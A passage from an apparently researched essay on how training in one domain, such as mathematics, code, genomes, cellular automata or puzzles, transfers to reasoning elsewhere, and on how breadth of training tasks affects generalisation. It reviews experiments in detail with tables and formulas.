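Practice in mathematics improved programming by 4.0 points, almost two-thirds as much as practice in programming did, but practice in programming didn't improve mathematics. Chaabane and colleagues conclude that mathematical training generalises better, and used only mathematics for the final model's reinforcement learning.

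Most of these differences are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the 3.5-point gain from training on mathematics amounts to about one extra problem. Chaabane and colleagues also report the best result they saw during each run, which tends to make gains look larger. The improvement in programming is the most convincing sign of transfer, but the starting model could already program. Before the reinforcement learning, it had trained on 3.1 million examples of mathematics, code, science, conversation and other tasks.

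Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5, training the 7-billion-parameter base model on up to 20,000 mathematics problems, 12,000 programming problems or 7,800 logic puzzles. Training on mathematics raised the model's average on two puzzle tests from 9.1% to 22.4%, and training on code raised it to 22.6%. Training on puzzles raised its mathematics average from 22.5% to 29.5%, but training on code instead lowered it to 19.2%. Training on mathematics lowered its programming average from 67.5% to 64.2%.

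Part of the apparent transfer to puzzles is probably another effect of format. In Zebra, one of the two tests, the solver must work out facts such as who lives in which house from a list of clues. The base model scored 0.3%, and training on code raised this to 31.2%. But a version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions scored 31.5% without this reinforcement learning. When Li and colleagues trained the base model on other puzzles, it scored 30.7% on Zebra with the template used in training and 0.6% with Qwen's usual template. The code training may have taught the base model little more than how to present its answers.

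In the other puzzle test, the solver has to decide which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. Training on mathematics raised the base model's score from 17.9% to 26.4%, while training on code lowered it to 13.9%. This pattern is more believable, because a general improvement in formatting should have raised both scores.

Results from the instruction-following model are easier to interpret because it could already lay out an answer. Training it on code raised its score on MATH-500 from 69.0% to 72.0%, and training it on puzzles raised it to 72.4%. Training it on mathematics raised its score on the truth-teller puzzles from 10.1% to 26.9%, but lowered its Zebra score from 31.5% to 24.6%. There seems to be some transfer between these domains, but it is modest and depends on the test.

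Very narrow training could also weaken a model's other skills. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on this game alone lowered the base model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 70.1% to 23.8%. When Li and colleagues combined the game with other mathematics problems, the score was 66.5%.

### Rewarding answers or copying solutions

The training method also affects how far the benefits spread. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a broadly pretrained model, on 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The other was imitation of correct solutions from a larger Qwen model. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

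| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (detecting false claims) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

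Reinforcement learning and imitation both greatly improved mathematics, science and planning. Only reinforcement learning improved programming, and imitation badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast when they tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Those models differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

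Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a model's average relative improvement on tests outside mathematics by its average relative improvement in mathematics, then multiplying by 100. The reinforcement-learning model scored about 80 on this index for other kinds of reasoning, which seems to mean that most of the improvement carried over.

Nearly all of that comes from the planning test. The base model's score there was so low that the relative improvement was over 500%, while the programming and science scores each improved by about 36%. Without the planning test, the index would be about 15. The index can also be high because a model learned little mathematics. A third model, which imitated shorter solutions, improved only from 13% to 16% on AIME 2024 and had an index of over 700.

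The individual scores are more informative. The model made substantial gains of 11 points in programming and 15 in science without practising either subject during this training.

### What the practice draws on

The gain in science is also the clearest sign that the model was drawing on earlier training. The 47,000 mathematics problems could not have taught it how a particular chemical reaction works or what a particular gene does, so many of the facts it needed to answer the GPQA questions must have come from that earlier training. The mathematics problems presumably trained it to work through a problem at length before answering, which helped it use those facts. Working at length would be much less useful to a model with no chemistry in its training data.

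Huan and colleagues also measured how much each kind of training changed the model. They had the trained models write solutions, then checked how the original model would have ranked each token they chose. On one word problem, the rankings differed at only 15 positions for the model trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 390 for one trained by imitation. Many of the words that reinforcement learning moved up in rank were connectives such as "but" and "so".

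Chaabane and colleagues cite earlier research that supports the same conclusion. It found that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but that the original model, given many tries, could solve at least as many problems as the trained one. On that account, the training mostly increases how often the model produces good solutions that it could already produce occasionally.

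The amount of feedback in these experiments was also small. In the run on 20,000 mathematics problems, Li and colleagues' model attempted each problem eight times on each of 12 passes, for a total of 1.92 million attempts. A reward that only distinguishes right from wrong carries at most one bit of information, so the rewards totalled at most 240 kilobytes. Qwen2.5 had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. Small amounts of feedback can still change behaviour a great deal. AlphaZero learned entirely from wins, draws and losses, though it played millions of games, and everything a player needs to know about chess follows from the rules.

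These results still offer some support for single-domain training. If mathematical practice improves programming, the model must be using some of the same internal mechanisms for both. A mathematics-only model would need that kind of overlap to reason about other subjects. But the models in these experiments were pretrained on mathematics, code and ordinary prose, often in the same document, so they had the chance to learn methods that work for all three. A model trained only on mathematics might learn equally good methods in a form that works only on mathematics.

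An experimenter could test this by applying the same reinforcement learning to a model that never had broad pretraining. Hassid and colleagues say that reinforcement learning requires pretraining because a model must sometimes produce correct solutions before they can be rewarded. Their own mathematics models already meet that condition, since the largest solves 79% of MATH-500. If more practice in mathematics also helped such a model learn programming from a few examples, the benefit could not have come from code it had already read. None of the reinforcement-learning experiments above included such a model.

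## Models trained on genomes, cellular automata and puzzles

A model trained on worked solutions, scientific papers and code comments may have learned to reason from the human explanations in that text. DNA sequences and artificial patterns contain no explanations, so if a model trained only on such data can work out an unfamiliar rule, it must have learned to do so without them.

Evo 2, the Arc Institute's genome model, is the largest model of this kind to be tested this way. It was trained on data from more than 128,000 genomes across all domains of life, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025). The biggest version has 40 billion parameters and took $2.25 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, nearly a quarter of the compute at the low end of frontier scale.

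### Inferring rules written in DNA

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested whether Evo 2 could infer a rule from examples in its prompt. Each rule turned one string of eight bits into another. Of the 100 rules, 30 were basic operations, such as reversing the string or filling it with its more common bit, and 70 applied two basic operations in a row. They gave the same problems to Qwen3 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The two families are roughly comparable in scale, and the largest of these Qwen3 models took $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ floating-point operations to train.

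The experimenters replaced the zeros and ones in the prompts with two randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo 2, or two randomly chosen digits for Qwen3, and put a third letter or digit between examples. They drew new symbols for every trial.

Suppose the rule is to flip every bit. Let 0 become A or 7, let 1 become C or 3, and let G or 5 separate the examples. With two examples and one question, the prompts would look like this, except that the real ones had no spaces:

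```text
ACACCCAA CACAAACC G AAACACCC CCCACAAA G CCAACACA
73733377 37377733 5 77737333 33373777 5 33773737
```

The correct continuations are AACCACAC and 77337373. Nothing marks where an input ends and its output begins, so the model has to infer both the format and the rule.

An answer counted as correct only if all eight symbols were right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all 100 rules, with eight trials per rule. Standard errors are between 2 and 4 percentage points.

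| Model | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Evo 2, 40 billion | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 13.4 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 13.1 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 13.5 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
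| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.8 |

With one example, Evo 2 scored far lower than it would have by repeating the most common output in the prompt. Its score of 13% to 15% is mostly luck. About a quarter of the correct answers are one symbol repeated eight times, and models given few examples produce such strings very often.

Accuracy then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, $n$:

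$$\text{accuracy} \approx \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \log_2 n$$

The starting value $\alpha_0$ was around 12% in both families. Across the whole range, each doubling of the number of examples added about 3.7 percentage points for the largest Evo 2 model and 2.8 for the largest Qwen3 model. The strategy of repeating the most common output did not improve with more examples. The largest Evo 2 model did significantly better than that strategy from 16 examples onwards, so it must have been using the string in the question.

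### Which rules the models learned

A prompt with 128 examples contains half of the 256 possible strings, which makes some rules easier than they look. If a rule keeps the right half of the string and sets the rest to zero, the prompt almost certainly includes another string with the same output, which the model could copy. Copying can't work when the rule flips every bit, because each input has a different output, so the correct answer never appears among the earlier outputs.

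The largest Evo 2 model got 62.5% of the bit-flipping trials right, while the largest Qwen3 model got none. When the rule was to repeat the string unchanged, Evo 2 scored 62.5% and Qwen3 scored 12.5%. Evo 2's results on these two rules are the best evidence that it was inferring something, although each score comes from only eight trials.

Qwen3 and Evo 2 were both nearly perfect when the output was always the same, and did well when it depended on a single bit. Qwen3 was better at some simple shifts and at some rules that require a count of the whole string, such as filling the string with the less common bit, where it led by 37.5 points. Evo 2 was better at rules in which several bits matter separately, but its accuracy fell to about 20% when all eight bits affected the output.

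Breslow and colleagues present the result as proof that a genome model can learn in context, without ranking genome models against language models. The result does not show that DNA teaches rule learning better than text does. Qwen3 easily learns to repeat a string when arrows and line breaks set out the examples in a familiar way, and its scores rose sharply whenever the prompt used actual zeros and ones. Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that their format may favour Evo 2. Long stretches of a few repeated symbols are normal in DNA but rare in text, and Evo 2's network design handles them particularly well.

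The language models gained more from size than Evo 2 did. Between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, the rate at which examples improved Qwen3's accuracy more than doubled. Evo 2 improved between 1 and 7 billion parameters, but the largest model did no better, although it took about 22 times as much computation to train as the middle one. Two models are too few to establish a limit, but these results suggest that a larger model trained on genomes might not keep getting better at unfamiliar rules.

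Breslow and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 model on a biological task within its own domain, identifying promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 48.2% with one labelled example, 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256. When the researchers scrambled the labels on the 16 examples, accuracy fell to 50.2%, so the model had been learning from the labels.

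Inferring a bit-string rule demands much less than general reasoning. Each rule takes at most two simple steps, and the model never has to decide which facts matter or plan a long solution. Evo 2 also learned slowly, still failing most trials after 128 examples. A program that knew the 100 rules could usually identify the right one from a handful of examples, and a person shown a few flipped strings would probably see the pattern.

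The experiment shows that in-context learning doesn't require human language. This fits the argument from compression, because genomes are full of repeated and related sequences, so a model that picks up a pattern from the preceding letters will predict the next ones better.

### Training on cellular automata

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, designed artificial data in which every sequence follows a new hidden rule, whereas the patterns in genomes come from evolution. They generated the data with neural cellular automata. A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the states of its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network serves as the rule.

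Lee and colleagues generated each sequence as follows:

1. Fill a 12-by-12 grid with random states from 0 to 9, treating opposite edges as joined.
2. Create a small network with random weights. It takes in a cell and its immediate neighbours and gives a probability for each possible next state, with nearly all the probability on one of them. Its weights stay fixed for the whole sequence.
3. Apply the network to every cell to get the next grid, and repeat.
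4. Compress the sequence with the program gzip. Keep it only if the compressed version is more than half the original size, which removes grids that freeze or settle into simple patterns. Otherwise, start again with a new rule.
5. Cut each grid into two-by-two blocks. There are 10,000 possible blocks, and each one is a token, so a grid takes 36 tokens plus a marker at each end.

A sequence of 2,048 tokens covers about 53 grids. The first grid is random, so a model can't predict it. To predict the later ones, the model has to infer the rule by comparing successive grids and then apply it. Memorising the rule wouldn't help, because the next sequence has a different one.

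Lee and colleagues trained transformers on 164 million of these tokens and then on ordinary web text, mathematics or code. Between the two stages, they replaced only the parts of the network tied to the vocabulary. They measured the benefit in perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. For models with 1.6 billion parameters, the first stage lowered perplexity from 14.66 to 13.82 on web text, from 8.11 to 7.70 on mathematics and from 1.92 to 1.84 on code. On web text, perplexity fell by 5.7%, which is equivalent to a drop of about 0.06 in loss.

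A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages, improved by about 6% and reached the other model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. The best model with 400 million parameters improved by 8.6%. The automata also worked better as a first stage of training than ten times as many tokens of natural language.

Results on reasoning tests were weaker. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the school word problems in GSM8K rose from 3.8% to 4.4% with one attempt per problem, and from 36.6% to 37.9% when one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough. On BigBench-Lite, a varied set of reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but fell from 15.4% to 15.0% with one. Training on automata seems to have made a correct answer more likely to appear among several attempts, with little effect on single-attempt accuracy.

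Most of the benefit was in the network's attention layers, which retrieve information from earlier tokens. When Lee and colleagues reset those layers after the first stage, much of the gain disappeared. They also found that the network had 22 times as many attention components that match repeated patterns as an untrained network, but this is a weak comparison because an untrained network hasn't learned anything.

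The benefit of automaton data peaked at a moderate amount when cells had 10 or 15 possible states, but kept growing over the amounts tested when they had only two. A frontier-scale run on automata would therefore need a carefully designed generator, and one that works well at small scale might not stay useful at larger scale.

### Simpler artificial data

Even simpler programs can produce useful training data. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) generated sequences by balancing brackets, sorting symbols, removing duplicates and updating a simulated memory. In one experiment, they trained tiny two-layer transformers on this data, then fine-tuned them to recall the value of one marker from a list of 30 markers and their values. Accuracy was 10% without pretraining and 98% after pretraining on balanced brackets.

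The two tasks are similar, since a closing bracket also has to match an earlier symbol. Other data helped with other skills. Data from Rule 110, a one-dimensional cellular automaton, improved the addition of numbers written backwards. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within the best training sequences, performance fell to the level of a model with no first stage, so the structure of the data mattered.

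In larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, training first on artificial tokens equal to 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data lowered the loss on web text, code and mathematics. With this first stage, models needed 55% of the original web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach the same loss as models trained without it.

### Whether the benefit lasts

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 disagree about how much these methods help. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the cellular-automaton experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then reduced the standard deviation of the tokens' random initial representations from 1 to 0.02. This improved the model trained only on text by 9.0%, and it no longer did worse than the model also trained on cellular automata. Much of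 the original gain may therefore have come from compensating for poor initial values.

That result isn't a complete refutation, because Stern and colleagues didn't search for the best amount of automaton data under the new settings. In a separate experiment that allowed for better starting weights, training first on automata or brackets still helped when only 50 or 100 million tokens of text followed, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion tokens.

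They also asked whether the first stage was worth its computation. For a fixed amount of computation, training only on text gave a loss at least as low as any alternative. This was true even when the model had to be trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of text, and also when the first stage was GitHub code and fresh text was plentiful. The models began to lose what they had learned about automata, brackets or code as soon as text training started.

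In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) found a more lasting benefit. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and continued some of the 3-billion-parameter runs to 100 billion tokens. At 3 billion parameters, the average score on ten tests rose by 1.3 points after a first stage on brackets and by 1.2 after one on cellular automata. The advantage from brackets lasted to the end of the longest runs. But they didn't vary the starting weights in the way that removed the gain in the other experiment, so the disagreement is unresolved.

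Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on nested brackets made models better at retrieving words from earlier in a long passage. It did not consistently improve their judgments of grammar, although earlier researchers thought brackets taught models something like grammar. Brackets and automata both require a model to find a particular earlier position. Removing duplicates requires only knowing whether a symbol has already appeared, and training on that task first lowered the average score by 7.2 points. Yet Jiang and colleagues had found the same task helpful for both text and code, so small differences in the set-up evidently matter a lot.

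When the second stage contained only code and mathematics, the gain from brackets fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. The drop may reflect the choice of tests, so it doesn't show that bracket training helps only models that later read ordinary prose. All ten tests are in English and cover things like reading comprehension and common sense, and a model with no web text would be bad at most of them with or without bracket training. The lower perplexities that Lee and colleagues measured on code and mathematics suggest that bracket training may have some benefit there too.

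### What carries over

Perplexity can also fail to reflect changes in particular skills. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained small models to track a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. They then trained the models on educational web pages and fine-tuned them to answer multi-step questions.

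The stack training raised the smaller model's score on MuSiQue, one of these question sets, by 3.9 points. This model has 135 million parameters, and the score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The model's loss on ordinary text was about the same with or without the stack training. The gains came mainly on questions where each step depends on the one before, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birthplace. Scores did not improve consistently on questions that compare separate facts.

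Models that started with queues, a very similar task, did worse on the questions than models that started from random weights, again with a similar loss on text. In a queue, the first item added is the first removed, so adding A and B, removing one item and then adding C leaves B and C, whereas a stack would hold A and C. Stack training helped most when it came first, and it gave no average improvement when it came after the web pages.

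It would be odd for stacks to help and queues to hurt if non-linguistic data taught a general ability to reason. The results suggest instead that particular operations transfer, such as looking something up and using the answer in the next lookup. These operations could still be valuable, and a domain that exercised many of them might produce broader ability than any one of these artificial tasks.

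Almost every model in the experiments with automata, brackets and stacks went on to train on language, code or mathematics before its main test. The experiments therefore measure how much the earlier training helps, and they don't show what a model could do after training on automata alone. The exceptions are tiny models that went straight from one artificial task to another. Shinnick and colleagues trained a 12.7-million-parameter network on stacks, then fine-tuned it on puzzles about following links in a shuffled list. It learned to follow four links almost perfectly, and it learned faster than networks first trained on several other kinds of artificial data. The test used no human text, but both tasks are simple and involve tracking symbols.

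Lee and colleagues hope developers will eventually do all pretraining on artificial data and then use a limited amount of text to teach meaning. An early check would be to take an automaton-trained model that has not yet read any text and give it the bit-string rules that Evo 2 received, written in the automaton-trained model's own tokens.

### Networks trained only on puzzles

Some researchers have trained small networks to solve puzzles without any language. *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters. It applies one network to a puzzle repeatedly, refining its answer each time without writing out any reasoning.

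A version trained on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles solved 87.4% of the test puzzles. Another version solved 85.3% of a set of 30-by-30 mazes. With two tries per puzzle, the same design scored 44.6% on the original ARC puzzles and 7.8% on the harder second edition. A separate network was trained for each kind of puzzle, so the Sudoku training did not contribute to the ARC scores.

The training sets were small, but the developers made 1,000 altered copies of each ARC example by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grid. They chose these changes by hand, knowing that they preserve a puzzle's logic. In Chollet's terms, some of the network's skill therefore comes from human knowledge built into the training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) also notes that the strong results depend on combining many answers at test time.

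The ARC score is still impressive for a network with so few parameters. Like CompressARC, it shows that solving some of these puzzles doesn't require knowledge from the web. Larger general models do better, however. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) introduces an improved puzzle network but reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a general model from 2025, scored well above it, with 75.0% on the first edition of ARC and 31.1% on the second. The comparison is rough because the general models took a different set of ARC puzzles.

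There is little evidence about what these networks can do outside puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) says researchers have mostly tested them on Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and it adds the Game of Life and arithmetic puzzles with missing operators. Some of the arithmetic puzzles have answers between 102 and 201, above the training maximum of 101. This is a useful test of generalisation, but only within one kind of puzzle.

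The networks take in a whole puzzle as a row of symbols and produce the whole answer, so they can't read a word problem. A fairer test would be to fine-tune a network trained on Sudoku to solve mazes, and measure whether it learned from fewer examples than a network starting from random weights. If it didn't, there would be little reason to expect training on Sudoku to help with programming or science.

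## Why breadth of training data matters for reasoning

The Sudoku, maze and ARC networks each trained on one kind of puzzle, so their scores don't show what more variety would have added. Researchers make two claims about breadth, the number of distinct tasks or rules in a dataset. The first is that a model needs breadth to generalise, because it can memorise a few tasks without learning a method. The second is that a model sometimes needs breadth to learn even one hard skill, because it has to learn easier skills on the way. Both claims would count against single-domain training if the tasks had to come from many subjects, but not if one subject could supply enough of them.

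### From memorised rules to new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many tasks a model must practise before it can solve new ones. Each task was a hidden rule $w$, a list of eight numbers. The inputs $x$ were also lists of eight numbers, and the answer to each was

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_8x_8 + \text{noise}$$

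Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of $M$ rules at random and trained a transformer from random weights using only those rules. The transformer saw 16 inputs with their answers, one after another, and had to predict each answer from the examples before it. The researchers then tested it on newly drawn rules.

Two strategies are possible. A model can memorise the $M$ rules and average them, giving the most weight to those that fit the examples in the prompt. Or it can work out the rule from the examples with a standard method called ridge regression, which works for any rule. The two estimates of $w$ are

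$$\hat{w}_{\text{memory}}=\frac{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}} \qquad\qquad \hat{w}_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\mathsf T}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y$$

Here $S_i$ is the total squared error of the memorised rule $w_i$ on the examples, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $X$ and $y$ are the example inputs and answers. The formula on the right contains no memorised rules.

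When trained on up to about 64 rules, the transformer behaved like the memoriser, doing very well on familiar rules and badly on new ones. With more rules, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, most sharply between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Training on more examples of the same rules made the transformer more like the memoriser below that range and more like ridge regression above it.

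Lack of memory doesn't obviously explain the change. The network had roughly 1.6 million parameters, while a list of 32,768 rules contains only 262,144 numbers. The transformer also did better on new rules than a memoriser whose stored rules Raventós and colleagues had blurred by the best possible amount. Memorising would have given a slightly lower training loss. The bias towards the general method must therefore have come from the network and the way it learns, as Goldblum and colleagues' experiments with simple sequences also suggest.

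The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of the rules doubled, reaching about 65,000 rules at length 32. This growth is slow compared with the number of rules needed to cover all the possibilities, which rises exponentially with length. A model apparently doesn't need to practise something close to every task it will meet.

The effect of model size is less clear. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Widening the larger transformer had no effect on its threshold. If extra capacity makes memorising easier, a frontier-scale model could need far more tasks than these networks did.

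The most worrying result for a single-domain run is that, below the threshold, more data without more tasks made the model worse at new tasks. Training repeatedly on the same corpus, or generating millions of variations on the same few problems, could have this effect. Raventós and colleagues say it isn't clear how to divide a language corpus into tasks, so nobody can yet say which side of such a threshold GitHub is on. They also drew the new rules from the same random distribution as the training rules, so the transformer had learned to solve any problem of one type, which is much less than general reasoning.

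In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) found a similar threshold for instructions. They trained small GPT-2 models to replace part of a string according to a stated rule. For example, the rule "an becomes ox" turns "banana" into "boxana". The training set always had a million examples, but the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones, however many examples of each rule they had seen, while models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded.

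Real corpora contain some tasks far more often than others, so Zhang and colleagues also tried uneven mixtures. With 10,000 rules or more, the imbalance did little harm. With 1,000, accuracy on new rules collapsed once the mixture became too uneven, because many of the rules rarely appeared in the training data.

The kind of string mattered as well as the number of rules. In another experiment, every rule involved strings with a strict pattern, such as each letter repeated several times. Models trained on 500 or fewer of these rules never learned to handle less regular strings. Using thousands of rules helped, as did mixing several kinds of pattern, but models trained on the strictest patterns still did poorly on anything else.

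### Seeing the same thing in different contexts

Training data can also present information in too few contexts. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers on 100 invented facts, each a pair of tokens, like a country and its capital. They inserted the facts into random filler generated from ten templates. The templates could differ in the statistics of the filler, in where the two halves of the fact appeared, or in both. Each fact appeared in only one template for some networks and in up to nine for others, but it appeared about equally often for every network.

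The test was to complete a fact in a template where it had never appeared. When each fact had appeared in only one or two templates, the result depended on how the templates differed:

- If only the positions differed, the networks were very bad at recalling the facts.
- If only the filler differed, they learned the facts with a slight delay, but their predictions of the filler became less accurate as training continued.
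- If both differed, the networks failed at recall and at predicting the filler.

All the networks learned to recall the facts perfectly in familiar templates, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Longer training didn't fix the worst failures. Networks that saw each fact in many templates also learned more slowly. After 3,000 training steps, a moderate number of templates gave the best recall, but by 16,000 steps the networks that saw the most templates per fact had caught up.

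The failures came from the training process, because networks of the same size could learn the facts from more varied data. Behnia and colleagues copied parts of a successful network into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest on the low-variety data. When they copied the right parts, the new network could recall facts in unfamiliar templates.

A model that learns to track changing values only in Python functions might have the same trouble using that skill elsewhere. But the experiment tested facts rather than methods, and code presents the same operation in many contexts.

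### A larger and more varied set of worked problems

At a much larger scale, *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye et al., 2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One model trained only on a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the others, questions with worked answers made up a fifth of the training data. These came from either a large, varied set of 336 billion tokens or a smaller, less varied set of 1.2 million carefully chosen examples. The table gives average scores after pretraining, in percent.

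| Worked problems in pretraining | Mathematics | Academic subjects | Code | General reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 47.1 | 40.9 | 75.6 | 52.7 |
| Small set | 52.6 | 46.9 | 44.3 | 76.1 | 55.0 |
| Large, varied set | 75.6 | 54.4 | 49.9 | 76.5 | 64.1 |

The model trained on the large set scored 9.1 points higher overall than the model trained on the small one. It still led after Akter and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the small set, averaging 46.7% on a harder group of tests, compared with 37.3% for the other model.

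They attribute the lead to scale and diversity, but the experiment changed both together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It probably changed the amount of repetition as well. Answers in the small set averaged over 10,000 tokens, for a total of about 12 billion. To fill a fifth of a trillion-token run, the set would have had to be repeated about 16 times, well past the point where repeated data is nearly as good as fresh data. The large set could fill its share without repetition. Its answers were also much shorter, at about 550 tokens, so the model trained on far more separate problems.

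The comparison is also weak evidence about breadth of subjects. Both sets consisted mainly of mathematics, code and science, and all the models trained mostly on the same general corpus. The improvement could have come from a greater number of mathematics problems, which is consistent with mathematics scores rising 23 points while general reasoning scores hardly changed.

### When a hard skill depends on easier ones

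The clearest evidence that breadth can help with a single narrow skill is an experiment by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They trained small networks to compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in a group of bits is odd or even.

Each input had 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit had its own group of four task bits, whose positions the network had to discover. When only one control bit was on, the answer was the parity of its group. When all four were on, the answer was the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups. Michaud and colleagues call the four-bit problems atomic and the 16-bit problem composite.

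Researchers trained 40 networks on equal amounts of four atomic problems and a composite one. Within two billion samples, 27 of them learned the composite problem, most using no more than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite problem alone, and none learned it within the same limit. Only a fifth of the samples in the broad training were composite, so a typical successful network had seen at most 40 million of them, a fiftieth of the number seen by each network trained on the composite problem alone.

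To see why the 16-bit problem is so hard to learn directly, write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$ instead of 0 or 1. The parity of a set of bits $S$ is then their product, and for random inputs

$$y=\prod_{i\in S}x_i \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[y\prod_{i\in T}x_i\Big]=0 \quad\text{for every set } T\neq S$$

The equation on the right means the parity of any other set of bits doesn't help predict the answer. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant positions does no better than chance, because the remaining bit can reverse the answer. Training changes a network's weights a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the error. Here, finding only some of the positions doesn't reduce the error, so the network has almost nothing to guide it among the $4.9\times10^{14}$ ways of choosing 16 positions out of 64.

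A hundred random examples are almost certainly enough to rule out every wrong set of positions, and a computer can quickly find the right one with ordinary algebra. More data on the composite problem wouldn't help much, because the difficulty is finding the solution through small improvements.

With the atomic problems included, the network can learn in two stages. There are only 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, few enough for training to find the right ones. Once the network can compute the parity of each group, the composite problem is just the parity of four results. Suppose the 16 relevant bits are

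```text
group:    1011   0110   0001   1110
parity:     1      0      1      1
```

The four parities contain three ones, so the answer is odd. Counting the original bits gives nine ones, which is also odd.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks compute the four parities in one layer and combine them in the next. Networks with two hidden layers did learn faster than networks with one, and more of them succeeded (27 of 40 compared with 19). But this two-stage account can't be the whole explanation, because the networks with one hidden layer also benefited from the atomic problems, despite having no second layer in which to combine the results.

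*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives theoretical support for learning in stages. It studies tasks in which a model must apply several functions in a row, and proves that a transformer can learn long chains of functions by training on a mixture of short and long ones, without seeing the short ones first. In an idealised version of this training, the network learns its layers one at a time, in the same order as if it had started with the short chains.

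Michaud and colleagues describe their parity task as "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear whether effects this strong occur in real tasks. They also point out that many narrow systems do well when trained only on their own domain. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to be trained on a broad collection of text.

The successful parity networks also needed nothing from outside their subject, since their broader data consisted of easier parity problems. A code corpus already includes beginners' exercises and short functions as well as operating systems, so it provides easy steps towards hard skills. Developers of a single-domain run therefore shouldn't remove the easy material to concentrate on difficult problems.

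### Help from unrelated tasks

Training on other tasks can help a model learn a hard task even when they aren't components of it. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from random weights to infer a function from examples in the prompt. The functions included parity and several kinds of regression, where the answer is a number calculated from the inputs. Training on these tasks typically begins with a long plateau, when the model barely improves, before it starts learning rapidly.

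Kim and colleagues trained models on every combination of six tasks. The table gives the average number of training steps before the model left the plateau on three of them.

| Tasks trained together | Parity of two bits | Parity of three bits | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 | 35,600 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 60,300 | 13,800 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 3,200 | 1,900 |

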